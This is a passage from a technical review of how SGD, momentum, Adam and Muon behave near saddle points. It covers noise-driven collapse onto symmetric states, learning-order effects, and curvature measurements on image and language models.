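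They also measured a version of the trapping condition for AdamW, on pairs of units in a small transformer learning modular arithmetic. The condition, which includes the inward pull of weight decay, held at 50% to 62% of checkpoints, so the attraction towards identical units came and went during the run.

Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, derived a similar threshold from a continuous-time model of SGD. They use the term invariant sets for sets of weights that SGD can never leave, such as those with a vanished neuron or two identical neurons. They call SGD's attraction to these sets stochastic collapse. A network with four hidden layers of 1,000 units has 4,000 invariant sets with a vanished neuron and about 2 million with an identical pair. When only one direction leads away from the set, SGD is attracted to it if η exceeds 2|λ|/σ_h², where λ is the downward curvature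 and σ_h² is the variance of h. This threshold is 0.165 in the example above. The model has no upper limit on η because it leaves out overshooting.

### Experiments that end at saddles

The clearest demonstration uses lasso, a form of linear regression that sets some coefficients to exactly zero. It can be solved by writing each coefficient as a product uᵢwᵢ and training both weights by gradient descent. Every local minimum of the resulting loss gives the lasso solution, so any answer with more zeros must be a saddle. In a test with 200 coefficients, half of them zero in the true solution, SGD found that solution at small learning rates but ended with more zeros at large ones.

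A network with a single hidden neuron behaves similarly. Its loss on 100 noisy data points has a sharp minimum, a flat minimum and a saddle at zero weights. A common theory, based on the average squared distance, predicts that SGD will leave the sharp minimum for the flat one as the learning rate rises, and then diverge. In the experiment, SGD instead jumped to the saddle from either minimum and diverged only later. The network predicted new data much better at the saddle than at the flat minimum, and slightly worse than at the sharp one.

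In larger tests, *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* trained two-layer networks, with 200 each of inputs, hidden units and outputs, to copy their input when noise was mixed into the targets. After training, the second weight matrix had low rank when the noise was strong and the learning rate large enough. The boundary of this low-rank region matched the criterion applied to each direction separately, in both linear and tanh networks.

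The image classifier was ResNet-18, with 11 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10 by SGD for 100,000 steps with minibatches of 32, a constant learning rate and no momentum. A share of the images had random labels. As that share and the learning rate rose, the large convolutional layers became sparse, and the rank of the activations in the layer before the output dropped across a clear boundary. Larger minibatches prevented the drop in rank. The results looked similar whether the wrong labels changed at every step or stayed fixed. With strong noise and a small learning rate, the network kept its full rank but did no better than guessing.

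The ResNet-18 measurements cover rank and sparsity, not the Hessian, so they do not prove that the weights ended at a saddle of the full loss. "Ending at a saddle" also has a limited meaning here. In a smaller matrix factorisation experiment, the gradient's component along the collapsed directions settled to zero, but the full gradient never did, and the rest of the network kept changing.

Chen and co-authors looked for collapse in networks trained with correct labels. They trained VGG-16 (another image classifier) on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on the 100-class CIFAR-100, replacing ReLU with GELU, and grouped neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights were nearly the same. Several layers contained large groups of near-copies, and higher learning rates usually left fewer distinct neurons. Changing the minibatch size did not consistently raise or lower the number of distinct neurons, which an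 explanation based only on noise strength does not predict.

### Does noise change the stages of learning?

In the staged learning described earlier, each stage usually adds a mode or a neuron, but noise could also remove them. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) proposes that training jumps in both directions between more and less symmetric states. Linear networks offer the most precise test, but the results of two studies on them seem to conflict.

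Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, model SGD as a continuous random process. They assume uncorrelated Gaussian inputs, fresh examples at every step, balanced layers and modes that do not mix. For two layers, the variance of the noise in a mode per unit of time is

4(η/b)(2(τ − m)² + σ²)m²

where τ is the strength of the mode, m is how much of it the network has learned, b is the minibatch size and σ² is the variance of the label noise. Without label noise, this peaks when the network has learned half of the mode, and at 60% for four layers. A peak in the noise therefore signals that a mode is about to be complete.

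In their experiments with networks of four and six layers, SGD learned the modes in the same order as gradient descent, from strongest to weakest, but more slowly. They conclude that noise does not fundamentally change the staged dynamics. The continuous model was much less accurate about speed. In one comparison, SGD took 200 units of time to learn all the modes, while a simulation of the model took 30.

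Chen and colleagues used a similar model with two layers and found that SGD never learns modes of strength below ηζ²/2, where ζ² is the variance of the gradient noise. The two results differ mainly in the size of the noise. Putting the noise variance of Corlouer and co-authors at m = 0 into this threshold gives the condition for collapse as

τ < (η/b)(τ² + σ²/2)

With η = 0.1, minibatches of 32 and label noise of variance 1, only modes weaker than about 0.0016 collapse. With minibatches of one example, the threshold is about 0.05. The modes in the earlier example, with strengths 3, 1 and 0.5, would survive in either case, and the network would learn them in the usual order.

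For two layers, the formula of Corlouer and colleagues also includes an upward drift from the noise that stays positive at m = 0, which would rule out collapse. That drift should vanish there, because SGD cannot move a mode's weights once they are all zero.

Depth matters too. In a chain of three weights of equal size v, the gradient near the origin is proportional to v², so the noise fades faster than the distance. With xy equal to 1.2 or −1 and η = 0.5, two typical steps multiply v by

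(1 + 0.6v)(1 − 0.5v) = 1 + 0.1v − 0.3v²

This is above 1 whenever v is below ⅓. Close to the origin, the typical run slowly moves away, whereas the two-weight network with the same data and learning rate collapses. The noise therefore cannot trap a chain of three or more layers at zero weights by this mechanism. This may be one reason the four- and six-layer experiments showed delays but no lost modes.

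### Learning rates that shrink

The theorem of Mertikopoulos and colleagues for shrinking learning rates does not cover Type-II saddles, because it requires noise in every direction at every point. Still, the criterion suggests that shrinking the learning rate helps, because the saddle repels SGD once η falls below the threshold.

Whether this is useful depends on how fast the learning rate shrinks. In the example with h equal to 1 or −1.2, if the learning rate at step k is 0.5/k, the typical distance from the saddle grows only like k^0.05 and takes about 10²⁰ steps to increase tenfold. With 0.5/√k, it increases a millionfold in about 24,000 steps. A real run stops after a fixed number of steps, so weights that collapsed while the learning rate was high may still be near the saddle at the end.

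### Does collapse harm the final network?

Collapse removes whatever is weak compared with the minibatch noise, so it helps when the weak parts of the data are themselves noise. Chen and colleagues studied a linear network trained on the noisy outputs of a low-rank network. The weakest modes in such data come mostly from the noise in those outputs, and networks that failed to learn them predicted new data better.

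In their model, how long training stays at a high learning rate matters, as well as how high the rate is. For example, with a mode of strength 0.5, a noise variance of ζ² = 14 and a learning rate of η = 0.1, the threshold is 0.7, so the mode shrinks, typically by a factor of about 3,000 over 200 steps. If the learning rate then drops to 0.01, the threshold falls to 0.07 and the mode grows again, but it takes about 930 steps to return to its original size. If training stops before then, the mode is still missing from what the network has learned.

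This could explain why training for longer at a high learning rate, even after the loss has stopped improving, often gives better final accuracy. Chen and co-authors tested it on their two image classifiers by lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 at different times. Later drops gave higher test accuracy and fewer distinct neurons, but the experiment does not separate the effect of collapse from other effects of a long high-rate phase. *Deep Weight Factorization* (2025) suggests the same explanation for networks in which each weight is a product of several factors.

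Label noise can also help without trapping training at a saddle. In the two-weight network, the difference w₁² − w₂² stays constant under gradient flow, but each SGD step multiplies it by 1 − η²c², where c is the current error times the input. Random labels keep c away from zero, so the larger weight shrinks until the two are balanced. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* that a similar shrinkage takes wide two-layer linear networks out of the lazy regime. They also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 while randomly changing 5% to 20% of the labels at each step. Test accuracy was about 1.5 percentage points higher than with plain SGD, and the network kept more of its accuracy after they removed most of its weights.

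The harm is clearest when a network has to learn something new. In *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two ReLU neurons on a task that makes them point the same way, then switched to a task that requires them to separate. Full-batch gradient descent separated them in all 64 runs, however long the first task had lasted. SGD with minibatches of 16 separated them in all 64 runs after 100,000 steps on the first task, but in 59 after 200,000, 20 after 300,000 and 7 after 400,000.

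The cause is slightly different from the random factors above. Two ReLU neurons at a small angle δ receive different updates only from inputs that switch one on and the other off, and these make up a fraction δ/π of all inputs. Every other input acts on both neurons alike, and weight decay keeps pulling them together. The expected number of useful examples in the whole rest of training is therefore limited, to about

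bδ/(πβη)

where β is the strength of weight decay. With b = 16, β = 0.05 and η = 0.001, it falls below one once δ is under 0.00001 radians. Training for longer does not help after that, though larger minibatches do. At δ = 0.0001 and η = 0.01, raising the minibatch size from 1 to 64 raised the share of runs that recovered from 8% to 94%. For a fixed length of pretraining, a small enough learning rate also restores recovery, but it has to be exponentially smaller the longer the first task lasts. In a wide network, other neurons might learn the new task instead, and Zhao and co-authors leave open how often such pairs would matter there.

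Collapse can also hurt at the start of training, if the initial weights are small enough to put the network near the saddle at the origin. *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* suggests this as a possible reason why transformers need a warm-up, in which the learning rate starts low and rises slowly. A direct way to avoid the traps is to remove the symmetry. In *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization*, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2024) propose a method that eliminates almost all the collapsed states that symmetry creates, without knowing which symmetries the network has. It tended to improve training or final performance in problems where collapse was a particular concern.

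## Do momentum, Adam and Muon leave saddles differently?

Momentum, Adam and Muon all leave saddles faster than plain gradient descent in the simple models researchers have analysed. Muon also changes the order in which a network learns, and in several small tests, networks trained with it generalised worse than those trained with SGD. Minibatch noise seems to restore part of the usual order.

### Momentum

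Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one. In the heavy-ball method, a step is

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η∇L(wₖ) + μ(wₖ − wₖ₋₁)

where μ is a number between 0 and 1, often 0.9. Nesterov's method is similar but computes the gradient slightly further ahead, in the direction of the last step.

Along a downward direction near a saddle, the gradient points the same way at every step, so the steps build up. O'Neill and Wright (2017), in *Behavior of Accelerated Gradient Methods Near Critical Points of Nonconvex Functions*, calculated how much this helps on a quadratic. Along a direction with eigenvalue λ < 0, the distance from the saddle soon grows by a constant factor a per step, where a is the larger solution of

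a² − (1 + μ + η|λ|)a + μ = 0

Without momentum, the growth factor per step, a, is 1 + η|λ|. With μ = 1 − η|λ|, it is 1 + √(η|λ|), which exceeds 1 by much more when the saddle is flat. The table gives the number of steps the displacement from the saddle needs to grow from 10⁻⁶ to 1 with η = ¼.

| Downward eigenvalue | No momentum | μ = 0.9 | μ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 35 | 22 | 21 |
| −0.02 | 2,770 | 380 | 212 |
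| −0.0002 | 276,000 | 27,800 | 2,840 |

Momentum helps most at flat saddles, but it never raises the growth per step by more than a factor of 1/(1 − μ), which is 10 for μ = 0.9. When μ is close to 1, the weights also oscillate for a long time along directions that curve steeply upward. Each step multiplies the size of the oscillations by √μ, which shrinks them by only 0.25% when μ = 0.995.

O'Neill and Wright also extended the theorem of Lee and colleagues to the heavy-ball method. They treat the current and previous weights as a single point, so each step is again an invertible map. If both start at random, slightly different values, the probability of converging to a given strict saddle is zero.

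Liu and Yuan (2023), in *Almost Sure Saddle Avoidance of Stochastic Gradient Methods*, proved the same result for heavy-ball and Nesterov steps with noisy gradients, and for smooth connected sets of strict saddles. Their proof requires the learning rate at step n to shrink like 1/nᵖ, with ½ < p ≤ 1. Unlike Mertikopoulos and colleagues, they require the gradients and the noise to be bounded only within each bounded region of parameter space, which holds for ordinary training on a finite data set.

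Two of their other assumptions are harder to meet. The first, which Mertikopoulos and colleagues also make, is that there is noise in every direction at every point, but overparameterised networks usually lack this. The second is that the gradient stays away from zero far from the origin. This fails for the two-weight network because its gradient is zero all along its curve of minima.

### Adam and RMSProp

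RMSProp keeps a running average v of the squared gradient for each weight, and divides that weight's step by its square root:

w ← w − ηg/√v

where g is the minibatch gradient. Adam does the same and adds momentum, and AdamW also shrinks the weights directly at each step.

Staib, Reddi and colleagues (2019), in *Escaping Saddle Points with Adaptive Gradient Methods*, argue that this division makes the noise more even. They analyse a version that uses the whole matrix G, the average of ggᵀ, and multiplies each gradient by G^(−1/2). The noise in the rescaled gradient then has covariance

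I − G^(−1/2) ∇L ∇Lᵀ G^(−1/2)

Near a critical point, ∇L is close to zero, so the noise covariance is close to the identity matrix and the noise is almost equally strong in every direction, including the escape directions.

They proved that this method reaches an approximate second-order stationary point after about ε⁻⁵ stochastic gradients, where ε is the accuracy. The proof assumes that there is already some noise along the escape directions, and that the Hessian and a matrix G change smoothly with the weights. The algorithm also occasionally takes a larger step and estimates G before training starts. Their upper bound for RMSProp is smaller than their upper bound for SGD if the largest eigenvalue of G is below 1, but this does not prove that RMSProp is faster.

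The matrix G would be as large as the Hessian, so practical optimisers keep only one average per weight. Staib and colleagues say their proof technique can handle this version. However, it evens out the noise only between individual weights, and an escape direction usually combines many weights.

Their experiment uses a saddle with eigenvalues 1 and −0.1, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in the upward direction and 0.1 in the downward one. SGD needed η = 0.01 to escape as fast as RMSProp did with η = 0.001. RMSProp divides by 0.1 along the escape direction, which makes its learning rate there ten times larger. This both strengthens the noise and speeds up growth, and the earlier formula for escape time suggests that the faster growth matters more here. With η = 0.001, the formula gives about 43,000 steps for SGD to travel a distance of 0.5 and about 3,100 for RMSProp. If RMSProp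 only strengthened the noise, it would need about 20,000 steps.

At degenerate saddles, the difference is even greater. *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, 2026) studies sign descent in place of Adam. Sign descent moves every weight by η in whichever direction lowers the loss, however small the gradient is. In the chain with four small layers, gradient descent with η = 0.1 took about 5 million steps to grow the weights from 0.001 to 0.1. Sign descent with η = 0.001 takes 99 steps, regardless of depth.

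Jacobs and colleagues proved that, in the continuous-time limit, sign descent leaves saddles faster than gradient descent in diagonal linear networks of any depth. In their fine-tuning experiments, SGD with a small learning rate stayed at a saddle that Adam left. Adam itself is slower than sign descent when the gradients are noisy, because it divides by the typical size of a minibatch gradient. If the average gradient is a tenth of that size, the weights drift at about a tenth of the speed of sign descent.

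### Muon

Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole. If its gradient (with momentum) has the singular value decomposition USVᵀ, Muon discards the singular values in S and takes the step

W ← W − ηUVᵀ

so that every direction in the gradient gets a step of the same size. In practice, it approximates UVᵀ with a few matrix multiplications. The language model DeepSeek-V4 was trained with Muon, according to Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*.

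Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026), in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, studied Muon without momentum on the two-layer linear network from the section on stages. Once the weight matrices line up with the modes of the data, each mode's singular value in both matrices grows by η per step. A mode of strength τ is complete when both values reach √τ, so the weakest mode finishes first. For the earlier example, the times are:

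| Mode | Gradient flow, ρ = 10⁻⁸ | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 18.4 | 0.7 |

Smaller initial weights hardly change how long Muon takes to learn each mode, and the loss has no plateaus. At time 0.5, Muon has learned an amount 0.25 of every mode, so stopping early leaves a full-rank network, whereas gradient flow would leave a low-rank one.

With a constant learning rate, the weights end up oscillating around the solution, so η has to shrink for the loss to converge. They can also oscillate around the saddle at the origin. If the two-weight network starts at (−0.01, 0.01) with η = 0.02, the first Muon step takes it to (0.01, −0.01), the next takes it back, and the cycle repeats forever. A smaller learning rate avoids this cycle.

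Rhee and colleagues support these results with calculations and simulations but not rigorous proofs. In *From Parallel to Sequential*, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) prove the growth formula for the continuous-time limit, assuming that the matrices are aligned with the modes from the start.

Like gradient descent, neither Adam nor Muon can separate two neurons that are exactly identical.

### What Muon's networks learn

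Dragutinović and colleagues tested whether learning everything at once harms generalisation. In one test, the network had seven types of input and seven types of output, each with its own linear layer, and a shared 64 × 64 layer in between. The task was always to map the same four items to the same four vectors, but training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings of input and output type. With SGD, the network learned the shared rule and solved the unseen pairings. Muon without momentum also reached perfect training loss, but the network memorised the training pairings and did poorly on the others. The shared layer had a rank of about 4 with SGD, which is the rank the task needs, and a much higher rank with Muon.

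They also trained a two-layer transformer to continue sequences that count around a cycle of eight numbers in fixed jumps. The training data had jumps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The model trained with SGD did nearly as well on the unseen jump of −2 as on the jump of 2, while the model trained with Muon did badly on −2.

The result can go the other way. In a test on handwritten digits, each training image contained an added pixel whose position revealed the label. On images without the pixel, SGD was more accurate than Muon if the training pixel had been faint, but less accurate if it had been bright, because SGD learned the strongest feature first, which was now the pixel.

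All of these tasks are small, and specific cases are deliberately left out of the data. Dragutinović and colleagues say these experiments do not settle what happens in large models.

### Noise brings back some of the order

Jacobs and Burkholz found that small minibatches make Muon learn modes in sequence again. The reason is easiest to see for a single mode. Without noise, Muon uses only the sign of the gradient, so gradients of 0.3 and 0.1 both produce a full step. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 often makes the sign wrong, and the average steps become 0.24 and 0.08. These are roughly proportional to the gradients, so stronger modes grow faster.

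With strong noise, the amount m that a two-layer network has learned of a mode follows

dm/dt = √m (τ − m)

apart from a rescaling of time. The formula assumes uncorrelated inputs, weight matrices that line up with the modes, and Gaussian noise that is equally strong in every mode and shrinks with the loss. Starting from tiny weights, the modes of strength 3, 1 and 0.5 reach half their strength at times 1.0, 1.8 and 2.5. The usual order is back, but the modes overlap and there are no long plateaus. Greater depth separates them more. In simulations of a two-layer network, small minibatches produced clearer stages than the formula does, possibly because real minibatch noise is not equally strong in every direction.

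They also trained two larger models with Muon and measured effective rank, roughly the number of substantial singular values. For DeiT-small, an image transformer trained on ImageNet, smaller minibatches gave lower effective rank at every learning rate tested. The effective rank of one part of the attention layers rose by about 42% from the smallest minibatch to the largest. For a language model with 162 million weights, trained on 3.2 billion tokens, making the minibatch four times larger raised the total effective rank by 0.6%, or by 0.3% when the learning rate grew with it. This increase is consistent but very small. We cannot tell from effective rank alone whether training passed near saddles.

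Minibatch noise does not always restore the order. Dragutinović and colleagues also used minibatches in the task with 49 pairings, and Muon still memorised. The noise has little effect under the formula unless it is large compared with the gradient.

### Does Muon's escape time depend on the number of weights?

Long, Gu and Xie (2026), in *Dimension-Free Saddle-Point Escape in Muon*, claim that Muon's escape time does not grow with the size of the weight matrix, while AdamW's does. They assume that:

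- near the saddle, the gradient is the sum of a low-rank signal, which comes from the negative curvature, and noise;
- the signal is spread evenly over the rows and columns of the matrix;
- the noise averages to zero, has independent entries with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and has a bounded overall size;
- the signal eventually becomes strong enough to stand out from the noise.

The paper acknowledges that gradients in language models often have heavier tails than it assumes. Even under its assumptions, the first phase of the escape takes time proportional to 1/(η|λ|), so escape from flat saddles is still slow. The second phase is short partly because the version of Muon the paper analyses multiplies its steps by the square root of the matrix dimension.

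Long and colleagues' comparisons with other methods are also unreliable. They describe the escape time of perturbed gradient descent as polynomial in the number of weights, but Jin and colleagues proved a bound that grows only as a power of the logarithm of that number. For AdamW, Long and colleagues' introduction gives an escape time proportional to D/λ², where D is the number of weights in the matrix, but their theorem gives only a lower bound of order √D. For an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix, D is about 67 million and √D is 8,192.

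They also trained a LLaMA model with 160 million weights for 10,000 steps, once with AdamW and once with Muon on most weight matrices. At several points they froze training and measured the loss around one weight matrix, along two directions taken from its gradient. Muon reached a lower loss and a higher effective rank than AdamW, and the loss varied about 100 times less along the main direction. The test did not measure negative curvature or escape times, and it used only one model size, so it cannot show how escape depends on the number of weights.

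### Which differences matter for the trained network

Momentum provably speeds up growth near a strict saddle, but whether this matters depends on the length of the run. In a run of 98,000 steps, it makes little difference if raising the momentum μ cuts an escape from 2,770 steps to 380. At a curvature of −0.0002, the same change in μ cuts the escape from 276,000 steps to 27,800, so the run leaves the saddle only with the higher momentum. Adam and Muon have a larger proved advantage at degenerate saddles or with very small initial weights, but the proofs cover only linear networks with a special structure.

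The order of learning can change the final network even when every optimiser reaches the same training loss, as the task with 49 pairings shows. This is the difference most likely to matter in practice, but the evidence comes from small models. Testing it in large models would require a comparison with SGD, but Dragutinović and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how to train large language models reliably with SGD.

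## Do measurements on real networks show training stuck at saddles?

Measurements on real networks often find downward curvature during training, but none shows a run stuck at a saddle for long. In several, the gradient stays far from zero while the loss keeps falling. In the largest set of measurements, on language models with up to 787 million weights, most checkpoints had downward curvature. After learning-rate warm-up, this downward curvature was usually less than a tenth as strong as the strongest upward curvature.

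### Random functions of many variables

The belief that saddles are the main obstacle came partly from physics. Bray and Dean (2007), in *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*, calculated how many critical points a random Gaussian function of N variables has at each height and with each number of downward directions (negative Hessian eigenvalues). Pascanu, Ganguli and colleagues (2014) explain in *On the saddle point problem for non-convex optimization* that when N is large, nearly all critical points lie close to a single curve, on which higher points have a larger share of downward directions. A critical point well above the global minimum is therefore almost certainly a saddle, and almost every local minimum is nearly as low as the global one.

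This follows from the distribution of the eigenvalues. At a critical point of such a function, the distribution is a semicircle whose centre moves left as the function's value increases. Half of the eigenvalues are negative if the centre is at zero, about 20% if it is half a radius above zero, and none if it is a full radius above zero. For a high critical point to be a minimum, all N eigenvalues would have to be positive by chance, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially with N. Choromanska et al. made a related argument for neural networks in 2015.

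A network's loss is not a random Gaussian function, though, and even simple networks don't follow the pattern. In the chain of D weights, every saddle has a loss of ½, far above the minimum of zero, but at most one of its D eigenvalues is negative. With 100 weights, that is at most 1% of the eigenvalues.

### Searching for critical points

Dauphin and colleagues tested the prediction on small networks, using MNIST and CIFAR-10 images shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. To find critical points they used Newton's method, which divides the gradient's component along each Hessian eigenvector by the eigenvalue. The method is useful for finding saddles, though bad for training, because it can converge to them. On x₁² − x₂², for example, one Newton step lands exactly on the saddle from any starting point.

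For MNIST, half of the 200 searches started near the path of earlier training runs and half started from random weights. For CIFAR-10, the searches started from 100 networks trained for between 10 and 300 epochs. The points found roughly followed the predicted curve, with more of the eigenvalues negative at higher loss. The distribution of eigenvalues was not a semicircle, and many eigenvalues were close to zero.

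Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, doubt that most of these points were critical. Searches of this kind try to minimise the length of the gradient, or equivalently g = ½‖∇L‖². The gradient of g is H∇L, where H is the Hessian of the loss L. It is zero at critical points, but also wherever H maps a nonzero ∇L to zero. The search can stop at such a point, where the loss has a slope but no curvature along the gradient.

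One of their examples, reduced to one variable, is ¼x⁴ − 3x² + 9x. Its slope is x³ − 6x + 9 and its curvature is 3x² − 6. At x = √2 the curvature is zero and the slope is about 3.3, lower than at any point nearby, so a search for a smaller slope can end there. Gradient descent would continue past it to the only critical point, the minimum at x = −3.

Frye and colleagues first tested their search for critical points on a linear network, where these points are known exactly. The search recovered the right relation between loss and negative eigenvalues only when they kept only points with an extremely small gradient.

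They then ran 100 searches on a small nonlinear network trained to reproduce MNIST images. After 500 iterations, 14% had found likely critical points, 28% had stopped in regions where the gradient was not zero but the Hessian mapped it to nearly zero, and the rest had reached neither. The points that were not critical reproduced the curve of Dauphin and colleagues, but the likely critical points did not. Their loss matched that of a network with all its weights at zero, and only a few of their Hessian eigenvalues were negative, much like the saddles of the chain.

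The same experiment also measured how close ordinary training comes to a critical point. Frye and colleagues counted a point as critical if its gradient norm was below 10⁻⁵. While they trained this network, the norm never fell below 10⁻². Their networks were tiny, so this result may not carry over to large ones, but it fits the measurements on larger networks below.

Dauphin and colleagues had more direct evidence of a stall. They trained a network with seven hidden layers to reproduce MNIST images, and under SGD its error stopped improving at about 1.0. They switched to a version of Newton's method that divides by the absolute value of each Hessian eigenvalue, so that it moves away from saddles. The error fell to 0.57, below the previous record of 0.69. A small recurrent network trained on text also improved after the same switch.

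SGD had slowed down in these runs, but saddles may not have been the cause. Dividing by |λ| gives larger steps along every direction of weak curvature, including those that curve upward, so it would also speed up a run along a long, gently sloping valley. Dauphin and colleagues also tried a standard damped Newton method on the recurrent network, and it helped little, which favours the saddle explanation. But Frye and colleagues point out that the gradient still had a length of about 1 where the new method stopped, only about a tenth of its length during training.

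### The path that training takes

Instead of searching for critical points, one can look at the loss along the route from start to finish. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, drew a straight line from the initial weights to the trained ones and computed the loss at points along it:

w(α) = (1 − α)·w_start + α·w_end, for α from 0 to 1

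For most of the seven models Goodfellow and colleagues tested, the loss fell smoothly along the straight line from the initial to the final weights, with a flat stretch near the start. They found the same pattern in a two-weight network, where the flat stretch comes from the saddle at the origin. They also looked at the loss around the path SGD took. Two models had obstacles there, but they found no evidence that saddles or local minima slowed SGD.

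The loss along the straight line does not show how long a run stays near the saddle, however. In the two-weight network, the loss curve along the line looks almost the same whether both weights go from 0.1 to 1 or from 0.001 to 1. But gradient flow takes about 1.7 units of time to bring the weights from 0.1 to 0.5, and 6.4 units to bring them from 0.001 to 0.5.

The smooth descent also disappears in larger networks. Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, repeated the experiment with image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The loss stayed high along most of the line, and for ResNet-50 on ImageNet it did not visibly fall until the very end. Frankle also drew lines from later points in training. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the loss rose before it fell on lines starting from about step 16 of 62,560. These barriers disappeared on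 lines starting later in training. SGD does not follow these lines, so the barriers are not evidence of stalls either, but they remove the argument that training is easy because nothing blocks the way down.

The length of the gradient gives more information about the path training takes, because it shrinks towards zero as a run settles at a critical point of any kind. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) tracked the gradient over the full data set. With good optimisers, the gradient shrank during training on CIFAR-10 and for the language model BERT. It hardly shrank for GPT-2, and on ImageNet it grew, while the optimisers kept making progress, so the GPT-2 and ImageNet runs were not settling at a critical point.

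Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale a layer's output to a fixed size. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) argues that these layers can leave the loss with no critical points except where the curvature is enormous, and gradient descent with a practical learning rate cannot stay there. It can still lower the loss over the long run. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) describes training in which the weights keep moving while some properties of the trained network settle into a stable distribution. The loss curve can therefore be flat while the weights are still moving.

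### Downward curvature without a saddle

Negative Hessian eigenvalues appear throughout training, but they aren't enough to identify a saddle, which also needs a zero gradient. In the two-weight network at (0.5, 0.5), the Hessian has eigenvalues 0.75 and −0.25. The gradient there has length 0.53 and points along the direction of negative curvature, so the loss is falling fast.

Negative curvature can appear very close to a minimum. At (1.005, 1.005), the product of the weights is about 1.01, against a target of 1, and the loss is only 0.00005. The nearest minimum is about 0.007 away, while the only saddle, at the origin, is 1.4 away. Yet the Hessian has eigenvalues of about 2.03 and −0.01. The negative eigenvalue comes from the small remaining error and becomes zero at the minimum.

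*How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) predicts that the small negative Hessian eigenvalues other researchers had found late in training shrink in proportion to the training loss. In its experiment, the sum of the negative eigenvalues did fall linearly with the loss. Many other eigenvalues are close to zero. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016) computed the full Hessian for small networks trained on MNIST and found it extremely singular at the end of training, and more so in wider networks. Measurements near the end of training therefore cannot easily distinguish a minimum with many flat directions from a degenerate saddle.

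Alain, Le Roux and Manzagol (2019), in *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks*, trained a LeNet (a small convolutional network) with 3.3 million weights using RMSProp, and computed the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the Hessian during training. The directions of largest positive curvature stayed much the same, but the direction of most negative curvature changed. They took the direction of most negative curvature at step 2,500 and measured the curvature along it at other steps. At many of those steps it was positive. Near a strict saddle, by contrast, the direction of negative curvature stays fixed while the weights move out along it.

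Alain and colleagues also moved the weights along each eigenvector and recorded the loss. Along the direction with the most upward curvature, the quadratic approximation was good even for large moves. Along the direction with the most downward curvature, it broke down quickly because the loss curved up more than the Hessian predicted. Taken one at a time, directions of downward curvature offered the largest possible drop in the loss, and this drop did not shrink as training went on. They conclude that optimisers make poor use of these directions. This does not mean that training had stalled, and the far more numerous directions of upward curvature still offered a larger drop in total. They studied one network with one optimiser, and computed only the extreme eigenvalues, on a fixed part of the training set.

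### Language models

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, made such measurements on much larger models. They trained GPT-style language models with 43, 104, 344 and 787 million weights, using AdamW, and examined over 3,000 checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from more than 100 runs. In most runs the learning rate rose during the first 4% of steps, stayed constant, then fell during the last 20%.

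They summarise the curvature at each checkpoint by a number called saddleness:

ν = max(0, −λ_min)/λ_max

where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues. Saddleness is zero if no direction curves downward, and 1 if the strongest downward curvature equals the strongest upward one. In the two-weight network, it is 1 at the origin, 0.33 at (0.5, 0.5) and about 0.005 at (1.005, 1.005). The gradient does not enter the formula, so saddleness describes the shape of the loss around the weights and not how close they are to a saddle.

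For AdamW, Cai and colleagues do not use the Hessian H itself. They use

P^(−1/2) H P^(−1/2) + βI

where P is a diagonal matrix of the numbers by which AdamW divides each weight's step, β is the strength of weight decay and I is the identity matrix. This is the curvature that determines how AdamW moves. Rescaling by P does not change how many eigenvalues are negative, and weight decay can only raise them. A negative eigenvalue of this matrix therefore implies one in H, although the ratio between the largest and smallest can differ.

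Estimating λ_min, the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue, is hard because computing the Hessian on a single minibatch exaggerates the downward curvature. Suppose there are two minibatches and two weights. On the first minibatch the curvatures along the two weights are 1 and −1, and on the second they are −1 and 1. Each minibatch has a smallest eigenvalue of −1, but the average Hessian is zero. The smallest eigenvalue of an average is never lower than the average of the smallest eigenvalues. Cai and colleagues checked how much this matters by computing eigenvectors on ten minibatches at one checkpoint. The directions of strongest upward curvature nearly matched across minibatches. The directions of strongest downward curvature were almost perpendicular, so they were mostly specific to each minibatch.

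Their remedy is to use a fresh minibatch at every step of the calculation:

1. Add a trial amount c to all the eigenvalues.
2. Start from a vector of length 1 and repeatedly take a small gradient descent step with the shifted curvature, using a new minibatch each time. The minibatches' own downward directions tend to cancel, while one that they share makes the vector grow.
3. If the vector grows past a cutoff, c was too small to cancel the downward curvature, so try a larger value. If not, try a smaller one.

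A binary search finds the c at which the vector stops growing, and −c is the estimate of λ_min. The method can miss weak downward curvature because the vector then grows slowly. If the downward curvature is a hundredth of the upward curvature, the vector grows on average by a factor of at most about 2.7 in 100 steps. Cai and colleagues used 100 steps for the smallest model and 50 for the others.

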